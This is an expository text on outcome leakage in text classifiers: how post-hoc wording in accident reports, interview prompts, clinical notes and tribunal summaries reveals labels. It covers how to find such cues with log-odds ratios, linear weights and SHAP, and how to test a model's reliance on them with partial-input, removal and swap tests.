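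They proposed three remedies but tested none of them. The simplest is to leave out fields such as the title, which seemed to contain more outcome information than the others, although all four contained some. Another is to train the model once, delete the fragments it relied on most, and train again from scratch. They warned that this may also delete real precursors, so someone has to monitor what is lost. The last is to find telltale phrases such as "hospital", "taken to" and "injured person", and delete either the sentences that contain them or everything in the report after such a phrase. This could fail badly in reports that use "injured person" as the standard name for the worker. For example, it would delete "The injured person was cutting a steel pipe above head height", which describes only the circumstances.

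Baker and colleagues expect any of these remedies to lower scores, which they accept in exchange for learning something useful. They add that the result would be closer to real forecasting.

### Questions from someone who suspects the answer

The questions people ask depend on what they already think. A dispatcher who asks "is he breathing?" has formed a different view of an accident from one who asks "can he walk to the gate?" If the call record includes the questions, a classifier can infer the dispatcher's view from them without using the caller's answers.

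Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, found target leakage in a widely used collection of interviews for detecting depression. An animated character called Ellie conducts the interviews, and a person in another room chooses what she says from 191 set prompts. Each participant's label comes from a standard depression questionnaire. Several research groups had reported better results after adding Ellie's prompts to the participants' answers, which they attributed to the context the questions gave. Burdisso and colleagues suspected that the prompts revealed the label.

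To test this, Burdisso and colleagues trained two models, each once on only the participant's words and once on only Ellie's. The models were a Longformer, which is a neural network for long documents, and a graph network, which links interviews to the words in them and ignores word order. They used 107 interviews for training and 35 for evaluation, and 12 of the 35 were with depressed participants. Ellie's vocabulary in the training interviews was only 232 words, compared with 5,858 for the participants, but both models scored higher when trained on Ellie's words. Macro-F1 was 0.72 on the participants' words and 0.84 on Ellie's with the Longformer, and 0.85 and 0.88 with the graph network. The researchers then exploited the prompts on purpose, diagnosing depression only where both versions of the graph network agreed. This reached 0.90, the highest score from text alone on this dataset at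 the time.

The revealing prompts come mostly in the second half of the interview, where Ellie turns to past experience of mental health problems. A Longformer given only the second half of Ellie's prompts still scored 0.84, compared with 0.60 for one given only the first half. In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues examined, the graph network used just four of Ellie's questions. It did not use "have you been diagnosed with depression", which Ellie may ask anyone, and relied on follow-up questions, which reveal the participant's answer because she asks them after a yes.

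The scores are uncertain because they come from only 35 interviews. The graph network's gain from 0.85 to 0.88 reflects one more interview classified correctly, and the Longformer's larger gain reflects four. Burdisso and colleagues also tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and reported the best, which tends to inflate scores on a set this small.

In *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues repeated the comparison on the collection's 47 test interviews and on two other collections, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS. E-DAIC uses a fully automatic version of Ellie. In ANDROIDS, human interviewers spoke Italian with 116 people, 64 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. The table gives macro-F1 for models trained on each side of the conversation.

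| Interviews | Model | Participant's words | Interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, test set | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ANDROIDS, five-fold cross-validation | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS, five-fold cross-validation | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |

On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the Longformer does worse with Ellie's words than with the participants', while the graph network still scores 0.03 higher with Ellie's. But the graph network's score on Ellie's words fell to 0.62, from 0.88 on the 35 evaluation interviews, so the original scores overstated how well the prompts identify depression in new participants. The ANDROIDS result is much stronger. The model scored 0.98 from the interviewers' side alone, so the interviewers spoke differently to the two groups, even though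 they were told to prompt as little as possible. The model focused on questions about family, work and how the person had spent the last week. If the interviewers knew who was a patient, their questions would be post-hoc text in the full sense.

Ellie's prompts are available as soon as the interview ends, so they pass the timing test. But like the metal token on the X-ray, they are a shortcut that would fail in a clinic where everyone is asked the same questions. Watawana and colleagues suggest using only the participant's turns. This removes the questions, but a reader can easily work them out from answers such as "i haven't gone to therapy since i was a teenager".

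### Facts chosen with the ending in mind

Someone who writes a report after an event already knows how it ended when deciding which facts to include. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments on how this knowledge affects judgment. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some were not told how it ended. Each of the others was told that one of four possible endings was the true one, though most were given a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

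In all 24 comparisons, across four events, students gave a higher probability to an ending when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the estimate for a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. When other students were told to answer as if they did not know the ending, the average rise was still 9.2 points.

The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, and these ratings matter more for narratives. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. An author shortening the passage would probably keep that sentence if they believed the British had won, and might well cut it if they believed the Gurkhas had won.

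Later attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful one, with 890 participants, found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 participants in Brazil on the version in which people try to ignore the ending, and found no significant difference. Their estimate from all comparisons together was only 0.12. These failures leave the size of hindsight bias in this kind of experiment uncertain, but they do not refute it, because other kinds of study also support it.

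For her dissertation, *I knew it all along*, von der Beck (2018) had people write a text, whereas Fischhoff's students had judged one written by someone else. She gave 176 participants the same eleven short newspaper articles about an invented dam in Spain and asked them to use these to write a neutral, encyclopedia-style article. Some participants also learned that the dam had collapsed. Three raters, who were not told which group each writer was in, scored how far each article suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable. On a scale from 1 to 5, the articles averaged 2.49 when the writers knew of the collapse and 1.92 when they did not. An article that mentioned the collapse would have revealed its writer's group, so part of the difference may come from the raters' own hindsight.

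Von der Beck also discusses a real case, the Wikipedia article on the Fukushima nuclear plant. The version from eight weeks after the 2011 disaster strongly suggested that an accident was coming, while the version from just before the disaster did not. Most of the difference came from facts that people already knew before the disaster but had not put in the article, such as the risks of that type of reactor. Each of these facts could be true, predate the disaster and not mention it, and its presence in the article would still show that the disaster had happened.

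Accident investigators also select details in light of an outcome they already know. The main example in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) is an airliner that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The official report attributed the crew's errors to their hurry to land, citing the captain's request to "keep the speed up in the descent" and, ten minutes later, the first officer's remark that they would "have to scramble to get down". Dekker objects that the evidence for hurry comes from more than half an hour of flight, and that the crew had separate reasons for each remark when they made it. An investigator who knew about the crash picked out the remarks and joined them into a story, but nobody would have collected them after a safe landing.

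Dekker also describes wording that judges people by what they failed to do. Investigators write that a pilot acted "contrary to procedures" or that a crew could have recovered if they had raised the nose in time. Such sentences are common after accidents, although people also depart from procedures on days when nothing goes wrong. The investigation manual can bias a report too. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight manuals and concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the manual's assumptions about how accidents happen. If a company uses a more elaborate manual for severe accidents, the kinds of cause in a report will indicate how severe the accident was.

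### Why deletion cannot undo the choice

The sentence "He was not wearing a face shield" describes the time before the injury and contains no outcome word, but the safety officer included it because the fragment hit an eye. If the fragment had hit a foot, the report would more likely have described the man's boots.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose workers skip the face shield on 30% of jobs and the shield has no effect on injuries. When the shield was missing, safety officers mention it in 90% of eye-injury reports and 10% of other reports. A missing shield is therefore mentioned in 27% of all eye-injury reports and 3% of the rest. If the archive has equal numbers of both, 90% of the reports that mention a missing shield concern an eye injury. If every worker instead recorded shield use on a checklist before starting, a missing shield would not predict injury,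 because it would appear on 30% of checklists in both groups.

Deleting "left eye", "hospital" and "lost the sight" changes none of these numbers. Deleting the sentence about the face shield too would remove the hint, but also one of the most useful warnings on real sites. Changing "failed to wear" to "was not wearing" makes the wording more neutral, but the fact is still in the report because of the injury. A proper repair would add mentions of missing shields to the other reports that left them out, but in most archives nobody recorded them. The opening sentences of finished reports therefore cannot replace a job plan, even after careful masking.

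The construction study may contain an example of this. Its support vector machine gives the phrase "safety glasses" a weight of 0.947 as evidence for an eye injury. Report writers may mention safety glasses mainly when someone has hurt an eye, or the phrase may appear in reports of grinding and welding, where eye injuries really are more common. Baker and colleagues list the phrase among their useful examples, but one cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

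Direct measurements of how much classifiers gain from such choices are hard to find. Fischhoff measured judgments, and von der Beck used human raters. Medvedeva and colleagues come closest by comparing forecasting and classification on the same human rights cases. They point out that someone who knows the decision may leave out facts that proved irrelevant and emphasise those that mattered. However, the facts in the final judgments also include the government's side, while the earlier summaries describe events as the applicant reported them. The judgments may therefore be easier to classify because they contain more information, because the court chose the facts in hindsight, or both.

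Von der Beck's design could separate these effects, because all her participants worked from the same eleven articles. A researcher would need to collect many more texts written this way, remove every mention of the collapse, and train a classifier to tell which writers had known about it. Any accuracy above chance on new texts would have to come from how the writers chose and presented the facts.

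## Finding the revealing passages

Hindsight can shape a report without leaving any telltale phrase, but the other ways an outcome gets into a narrative mostly do leave words behind. A builder can find many of them by combining human readers with simple statistics. The search has five steps:

1. People who know the domain read a sample of narratives and mark the passages that reveal the outcome.
2. The builder ranks words and short phrases by how strongly they go with the label.
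3. The builder fits a simple linear model and reads its largest weights.
4. The builder measures how much each word contributes to the predictions of the real model, the one intended for use.
5. People decide which of the strong words and phrases the classifier may not use.

The list of cues should come only from training reports. If the builder also collects cues from the test reports, the cleaning will work better on those reports than on new ones.

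### Reading a sample

Expert readers can recognise a cue that appears only once, which no statistical method can detect. They need to know when the prediction would be made, and they should mark the exact passage and note whether it states the outcome or only lets a reader infer it. Ideally they don't know the recorded outcome, because hindsight can make ordinary facts look like hints, as in Fischhoff's experiments.

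Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, had two law PhD students specialising in employment law read summaries of UK Employment Tribunal cases. For each claim, the students first guessed who had won and then said whether the text gave the result away. Guessing first helps because a reader who feels sure of the answer can then look for the words responsible. At least one student marked a leak in 289 of 1,128 claims (25.6%). The instructions allowed about a minute and a half per claim, or just under 30 hours for each student.

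Watson and colleagues describe the marks as covering both explicit and implicit leakage, but the written guidelines had students check only whether the text explicitly revealed the outcome. The answer options didn't separate the two kinds either. A student who followed the guidelines strictly would have marked a summary as clean even if it said that the claimant "failed to establish" an allegation, so some of the claims marked as clean may contain implicit cues.

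### Ranking phrases by their association with the label

Readers can cover only a sample, but a program can count phrases in the whole archive. A standard measure is the smoothed log-odds ratio. Suppose a phrase occurs in *a* of *A* severe reports and *b* of *B* minor ones. Then

log-odds ratio = ln[(*a* + 0.5) / (*A* − *a* + 0.5)] − ln[(*b* + 0.5) / (*B* − *b* + 0.5)]

Each bracket is the odds of finding the phrase in a report of that kind. The added 0.5 is for smoothing. Without it, a phrase that never occurs in one group would get an infinite score.

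In an invented archive of 1,000 severe and 1,000 minor reports, "taken to hospital" occurs in 240 severe reports and 30 minor ones. With 0.5 added to each count, the odds of the phrase occurring are 240.5/760.5, or 0.316, in severe reports and 30.5/970.5, or 0.031, in minor ones. The ratio of these odds is about 10, and its natural logarithm is 2.31.

Ranking by this number alone puts too many rare phrases at the top. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, show this with speeches about abortion in the US Senate. The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, which is informative, but for "April" they were 7.4 times as high. Rare words reach extreme values by chance, so Monroe and colleagues divide the log-odds ratio by its standard error to get a z-score. For counts of reports, the standard error is approximately the square root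 of

1/(*a* + 0.5) + 1/(*A* − *a* + 0.5) + 1/(*b* + 0.5) + 1/(*B* − *b* + 0.5)

For "taken to hospital" this is 0.198, and the z-score is 2.31/0.198, or 11.6. The table adds three more phrases from the same invented archive.

| Phrase | Severe reports | Minor reports | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "taken to hospital" | 240 | 30 | 2.31 | 11.6 |
| "without a harness" | 240 | 30 | 2.31 | 11.6 |
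| "went back to work" | 20 | 400 | −3.46 | −14.9 |
| "Gate 6" | 6 | 0 | 2.57 | 1.8 |

"Gate 6" has a higher log-odds ratio than "taken to hospital", but its z-score is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. "Went back to work" has the strongest association, but its score is negative, so a builder who reads only the top of the list would miss it.

With more than two classes, the builder compares each class with all the others combined. Chhetri, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction*, did this for Texas crash reports and found phrases such as "were transported", which their initial word list would have missed. It helps to count phrases of up to three words and to keep common words like "to" and "not", which Monroe and colleagues advise against deleting in advance. Without these words, "not taken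 to hospital" would become "taken hospital".

The ranking treats each phrase separately, so it can miss a cue that writers express in many ways. "Driven to A&E", "airlifted" and "admitted overnight" may each be too rare to rank high, although together they reveal as much as "taken to hospital". Someone who has read the sample can group them and count the group as one phrase.

### Reading the weights of a linear model

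A phrase can be strongly associated with the label and still add little once a model has the rest of the text. Fitting a linear model shows which phrases a classifier would use. The usual choice is logistic regression or a linear support vector machine on TF-IDF features, which give a word more weight the more often it occurs in a document and the fewer documents contain it.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news collection, gives three reasons for using such a model to look for shortcuts. The model has one readable weight per word or phrase, gives the same result each time, and is too simple for anyone to credit a high score to sophisticated inference. Its drawbacks are that it ignores word order beyond short phrases and treats synonyms as unrelated.

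Single words are often not enough to identify revealing passages. In the tribunal study, the best linear model used three-word phrases, and "claimant failed to" was among the strong signs of a loss. Watson and colleagues point out that a model limited to single words cannot capture a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed", which reveals the result only when the words appear together.

A large leak can also produce small weights when it is spread across several words. If "ambulance" and "hospital" always occur in the same reports, training changes both weights by the same amount, so each ends up with about half the weight it would have had alone. Five such words would each have about a fifth. The builder should therefore read well down the list, and refit the model after removing the first batch of cues, because words that shared weight with those cues may then move up.

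### Attributions for the real model

A neural network has no single weight per word, so the builder needs another way to see which words it relies on. The most common method is SHAP, which gives each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

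Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of severe injury when a report contains neither "ambulance" nor "hospital", and 90% when it contains either or both. SHAP starts without the words and adds them one at a time. If it adds "ambulance" first, the prediction rises by 80 percentage points, and "hospital" then adds nothing. In the other order, "hospital" gets the 80 points. Averaging over the two orders gives each word 40 points, and these values add up to the whole change from 10% to 90%. With more words, SHAP averages over every possible order. Just 20 words have about a million combinations, so for a real document the software uses a sample of them.

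The example also shows why correlated words cause problems. Each word gets 40 points, but deleting either one alone would not change the prediction. *MinShap* (2026) makes the general point that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even when the other features make it redundant. With five interchangeable words, each would get only 16 points and might fall below a cut-off that it would have passed if it were the only one.

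The values also depend on how the software removes a word. It may delete the word, replace it with a blank or fill in something likely from the context. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that filling the gap without regard to the other words gives the same answer as filling it to fit them only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence almost never are. Blanking can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may mean little. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

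A builder can check whether an attribution method works on a particular model by planting a cue. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up words into copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments and set the labels according to those words. They trained models on the mixture, confirmed that the models had learned the planted rule, and checked whether each attribution method ranked the planted words highest.

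Results varied widely by method and model. One method, which multiplies each word's numerical representation by the model's sensitivity to it, always ranked a single planted word first for an LSTM, an older type of neural network, but did so in only 29% to 59% of cases for BERT, a newer type. Two-word cues were generally harder to find, and "taken to hospital" has three words. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, but they did test LIME, which also estimates each word's contribution by running the model on copies of the text with words removed. With BERT and 3,000 copies per text, LIME ranked a single planted word first at least 98% of the time, but when the cue had two words, only 59% to 88% of the words LIME ranked in the top two were correct.

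### Deciding which strong cues are illegitimate

These rankings show which phrases are predictive, but not which ones the classifier may use. In the invented archive, "taken to hospital" appears in as many severe reports and as many minor reports as "without a harness", so any score computed from those counts is the same for both. The counts don't record that a site supervisor could notice the missing harness before the work starts, whereas the trip to hospital follows the injury.

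Researchers have debated a similar problem for language tasks generally. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in language understanding every simple correlation between a word and a label is spurious, because a competent reader would not judge a review by the word "amazing" alone. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that these correlations are not all of the same kind. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" preserves the opinion, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. The correlations alone do not show this difference, so Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful ones requires domain knowledge.

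To recognize outcome leakage, reviewers mostly need to know when information becomes available. "He lost the sight in the eye" would pass Eisenstein's test, since changing it would change the severity, but the foreman can't know it before the cut. For each strong phrase, reviewers should ask whether someone could have written it by the prediction time. They need to see the phrase in several reports, because "hospital" is a leak in "taken to hospital" but a circumstance in "working on the hospital roof". The weights should be hidden from reviewers so that they don't assume a phrase is a leak just because it is strong.

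In the tribunal study, for example, the phrase "unauthorised deduction from" needs this kind of review. It was a strong sign of a win, and the study's phrase audit counted it as a leak. However, the study's own guidelines list "unlawful deduction from wages" as a type of claim, and an employee would have to name the type of claim before any hearing. The phrase may predict wins simply because employees often win such claims. Experts will not always agree on these cases. When a law professor and a law PhD candidate independently judged whether 30 phrases from the study were leaks, they agreed 73% of the time.

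### Next-day discharge after spine surgery

Two papers by the same team use SHAP to find revealing words in hospital notes. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) uses only the notes, while *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) adds structured data, such as demographics and procedure codes. The models in both papers predict whether a patient will go home the day after planned spine surgery at one academic medical centre.

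The notes-only paper covers 1,956 operations, 438 of which (22%) were followed by discharge the next day. The combined paper gives its cohort as 1,251 patients, but that counts only the training set. Adding the 313 validation patients and 392 test patients brings the total to 1,956 again.

For patients who went home the next day, Cho and colleagues kept only notes from the day of surgery. These notes still contained phrases such as "likely home POD1" (postoperative day 1), "anticipate discharge tomorrow" and "dc" (discharge). The researchers trained BioClinicalBERT, a version of BERT adapted to clinical text, on the notes and computed SHAP values on the training set. Words like "discharge" and "dc" were among the largest contributors to predictions of discharge.

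They then masked a word only if its attribution was in the top 1% and it matched a list of discharge terms they had written in advance, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". This rule could remove terms from their list but not add any. If SHAP had ranked "prescriptions" or "wheelchair" near the top, that word would not have been masked. To find new cues, they would have had to show clinicians the highly ranked words that were not on the list.

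The rule can also leave an obvious clue in place. In the notes-only paper's example, it removes only "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", even though "home" is also on the list. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a model may infer a masked word from its context.

After masking the training notes, they retrained the same model and tested both versions on unmasked notes:

| Notes-only model | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
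|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before masking | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| After masking | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that masking made the model more cautious and better calibrated. The precision and recall do show more caution. If they come from the 392-patient test set described in the combined paper, which they fit, the masked model would have found 50 of the 88 patients who went home the next day instead of 60, with about 26 false alarms instead of 38. The lower Brier score is consistent with better calibration, but it could also reflect other changes in the predictions. The team did not try masking the same number of random words, so the effect may not be specific to discharge terms. The combined paper reports the same comparison with rounded figures, so it is not a second confirmation.

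Whether these words are leaks is also debatable. The combined paper gives bed management and staffing as reasons to predict discharge, and a note such as "likely home tomorrow" is legitimate for those uses, like the rehabilitation booking described earlier. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the language may be legitimate planning and that their method does not separate it from leakage.

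### Checking the combined results

The combined paper's main comparison has more serious problems. Cho and colleagues trained four classifiers on the structured data and TF-IDF features from the notes, before and after the SHAP-guided masking. The paper labels both sets of results as validation results.

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier before | Brier after |
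|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| LightGBM | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

After masking, three of the four models detect no discharges. Cho and colleagues interpret this as extremely conservative prediction at the usual 50% cut-off and suggest a different threshold. They also treat the lower Brier scores as a sign of more reliable probabilities.

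However, the two sets of results do not seem to describe the same patients. Before masking, 70 of the 313 validation patients (22%) went home the next day. A model that predicts "not discharged" for everyone should therefore be right 78% of the time, as another model in the paper was when it did this on the test set. But the paper reports that 96% of the three masked models' "not discharged" predictions were correct, which implies that only about 4% of cases were discharges.

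The Brier scores support this reading. A model that misses every discharge at a 50% cut-off has given each one a probability below 0.5, which adds more than 0.25 to the total squared error. If 22% of patients were discharged, the average could not be lower than about 0.056, so scores of 0.02 and 0.03 are impossible. If 4% were discharged, giving every patient a 4% chance would score 0.038. The fall from 0.09 to 0.02 therefore can't be taken as evidence of better calibration.

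The logistic regression results do not fit the validation set either. The model's precision after masking was 0.69, and the smallest counts that round to this are 9 correct detections out of 13. With a recall of 0.09, 9 correct detections imply about 100 discharges, more than the 70 in the validation set. If those 100 were 4% of the cases, there would be over 2,000 cases, more than the entire cohort. Perhaps the team scored individual notes instead of patients, but the paper doesn't state this.

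Even without these discrepancies, masking would be an odd explanation for the collapse. According to the paper's methods section, a rule had already removed "discharge", "dc" and similar terms from the baseline notes, so the SHAP-guided step should have had little left to remove. The models also kept all their structured data, and LightGBM found 62% of discharges using only that data. Masking a few words in the notes would not normally bring that figure to zero.

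Finally, the rule for including notes depends on the outcome, as with the sepsis windows described earlier. For patients who stayed longer, both papers say they excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards. Someone who went home on the fifth day after surgery could contribute notes from the third day, and a note that mentions it is the third day would rule out a next-day discharge. The notes-only paper says elsewhere that it used only notes from the day of surgery, which would avoid the problem if that applied to every patient.

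## Testing how far a model depends on revealing text

A list of revealing phrases shows what a classifier could exploit, but not how much of its score comes from them. Four tests help to find out:

| Test | What the builder does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky against clean | Scores one model separately on cases with and without revealing text | Does the model do better where the outcome shows? |
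| Revealing text alone | Trains and tests a new model on nothing else | Is that text sufficient to predict the outcome? |
| Removal at test time | Trains on full text, then deletes the revealing text from the test cases | Does this model rely on it? |
| Removal before training | Deletes the revealing text everywhere and trains a new model | Does other signal remain? |

Different tests of this dependence can give different answers. The phrase "lost the sight" may be enough to predict severity by itself, even if a particular model gets most of its information from "ambulance". A model that did rely on "lost the sight" may also do nearly as well after being retrained on text without that phrase, because "ambulance" is still there.

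### Predicting from part of the input

A model trained on the revealing text alone is a partial-input baseline, meaning that it receives only part of the usual input. Language researchers popularized these baselines in work on natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, definitely false or neither. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" makes the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" false. Nobody can judge this from the hypothesis alone, so a model without the premise should do no better than always choosing the most common label.

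Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on only the hypotheses from each of ten datasets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, a large dataset of hypotheses that crowd workers wrote for photo captions, its accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for guessing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67% with a simpler classifier and traced the result to the workers' habits. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" were strong signs of a false hypothesis, although no single such word was common. Workers could easily contradict a caption about almost any activity by describing someone as asleep.

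Gururangan and colleagues then called a test case "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it did not. One model that read both sentences was right on 92.4% of the easy cases and 69.4% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on these accidental clues.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, objected that a clue can be enough to predict the label without a model depending on it. They chose 600 cases that probably contained clues, kept the sentence with the clue unchanged, and rewrote its context so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on the unchanged sentence would have kept its old answer. The model they tested, trained on the full input, gave the new label 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% of the time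 for the eighth, which changed the correct label from "neither" to "definitely true".

This is less reassuring for outcome forecasting. A language inference model is supposed to use both sentences, but a foreman's classifier that uses both the missing face shield and the lost eye won't have the injury as evidence before an accident happens.

Even when a partial-input baseline fails, a dataset may still contain patterns that reveal the label. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Only the pair of words identified the label, so a model given one sentence could only guess, while a model given both could score 100%. Real data contain milder versions of this pattern. When Feng et al. also gave a hypothesis-only model for SNLI the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from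 70.1% to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the cases it had previously got wrong.

In an accident report, "he left the site at 15:00" and "his shift ran until 22:00" each reveal little alone. Together they suggest that he was hurt badly enough to go home. A baseline given only one of these sentences would miss the leak.

### Deleting, retraining and swapping

Deleting revealing text at test time tests the model the builder intends to use. However, the score may fall only because the remaining text looks unfamiliar to the model, a problem that also affects attribution methods. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be with photographs. Blanking out a random 90% of the pixels cut their image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new model trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%.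 The remaining pixels still held enough information to identify most of the pictures, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar format.

Retraining avoids that problem but can hide the original model's reliance on the deleted text. If two phrases give the same information, removing one doesn't lower a retrained model's accuracy, however much the original model used it. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) describes how retraining fits a model to whatever information is left, which can produce unexpectedly high accuracy. A small drop after retraining shows that the deleted text was replaceable, not that the original model ignored it.

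Another option is to swap text instead of deleting it. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replace one part of the input with the same part of another case and count how often the prediction changes. For the grinder accident, a builder could keep the opening sentences and replace the ending with one from a minor accident, such as "He rinsed the eye and went back to work". A sound forecaster should give the same answer with either ending, because it should rely only on the opening. Across ten datasets, Elazar and colleagues found that reliance on part of the input depended mainly on the data, and that models did not always use the available correlations.

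An ordinary test score can mislead badly, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows for benchmarks in which a language model judge has to find the step where another AI system went wrong. In one set of 311 runs, the benchmark's makers had inserted an error in a way that left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning gave the right answer in 310 runs.

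Xu and Gao trained judges on these labels, and they scored 99.7% to 100%. When ordinary-looking reasoning was added after the error, with the error left in place, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not trained on the labels, fell by 4 and 9 points. The same cue was available to every judge, but only those trained on the benchmark depended heavily on it.

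### The tribunal claims

Watson and colleagues ran all four tests on claims at the UK Employment Tribunal, where one case often involves several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. The classifier had to predict whether the employee won, lost or got some other result, such as a postponement. The data covered 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. A language model, DeepSeek, labeled 32,030 of the claims for training, and a human expert who had the full judgments labeled the other 1,128 for testing. No case had claims in both sets.

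For each claim, the classifier received a description of about six words and a summary of the facts in about 80 words. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* generated these summaries with a language model instructed to leave out the outcome. The study therefore measures the leakage that remained after a first attempt to remove it, and raw judgments would presumably reveal more about the outcome.

Two law PhD students read the test claims, and at least one of them marked a leak in 289 (25.6%). To find revealing phrases, Watson and colleagues ran the 5,000 three-word phrases used by their best linear model through DeepSeek, which flagged 200 as giving away a result. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

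| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Full model | 62.27 |
| New model trained on the 200 flagged phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Full model, flagged phrases removed from the test claims | 60.85 |
| New model, flagged phrases removed before training | 61.62 |
| The law students, reading the same summaries | About 51 |

If outcomes are as common in the test set as in the whole collection, always answering "loss" would score about 22.

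Watson and colleagues also compared scores on leaky and clean claims. All but one of the standard classifiers had a positive leakage gap, meaning a higher score on the leaky claims. The exception, the model that used single words, scored 0.01 lower on them. This suggests that the leaky claims were not simply easier, because the single-word model should then have done better on them too.

Watson and colleagues attribute the exception to the limits of single words described earlier, but those limits are probably only part of the explanation. The students' guidelines included "struck out" as an example of a leak, and "struck" alone would be a strong clue.

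### Why a large gap moves the total so little

The leakage gap and the small effects of removal may seem to conflict. In fact a model can do far better on leaky cases without gaining much overall, as long as those cases are a minority. Let *s* be the share of leaky cases, and let *L* and *C* be the model's accuracy on leaky and clean cases. Then

overall accuracy = *sL* + (1 − *s*)*C* = *C* + *s*(*L* − *C*)

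The gap, *L* − *C*, therefore affects overall accuracy only in proportion to *s*. Suppose a model is right on 80% of leaky claims and 60% of clean ones. With *s* = 0.256, its overall accuracy is 65.1%. If perfect cleaning lowered its accuracy on the leaky claims to 60%, a drop of 20 points on about a quarter of the claims, overall accuracy would fall by only 5.1 points.

The same formula applies to the language inference results, where the share of easy cases was larger. About 67% of SNLI cases were easy, so the model that scored 92.4% on easy cases and 69.4% on hard ones should score about 84.8% overall. Gururangan and colleagues reported 84.7%. The 23-point gap between easy and hard cases raised the overall score about 15 points above the hard-case score.

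The formula is only a rough guide to the tribunal scores, because macro-F1 is not an average over cases. Removing the revealing text at test time lowered the score by 1.42 points, which would be about 16 of the 1,128 claims if the score were an accuracy. If all 16 were among the 289 leaky claims, accuracy on those fell by about 5.5 points. Removing the text before training lowered the score by 0.65 points, which on the same assumptions is about 7 claims, or 2.5 points on the leaky ones.

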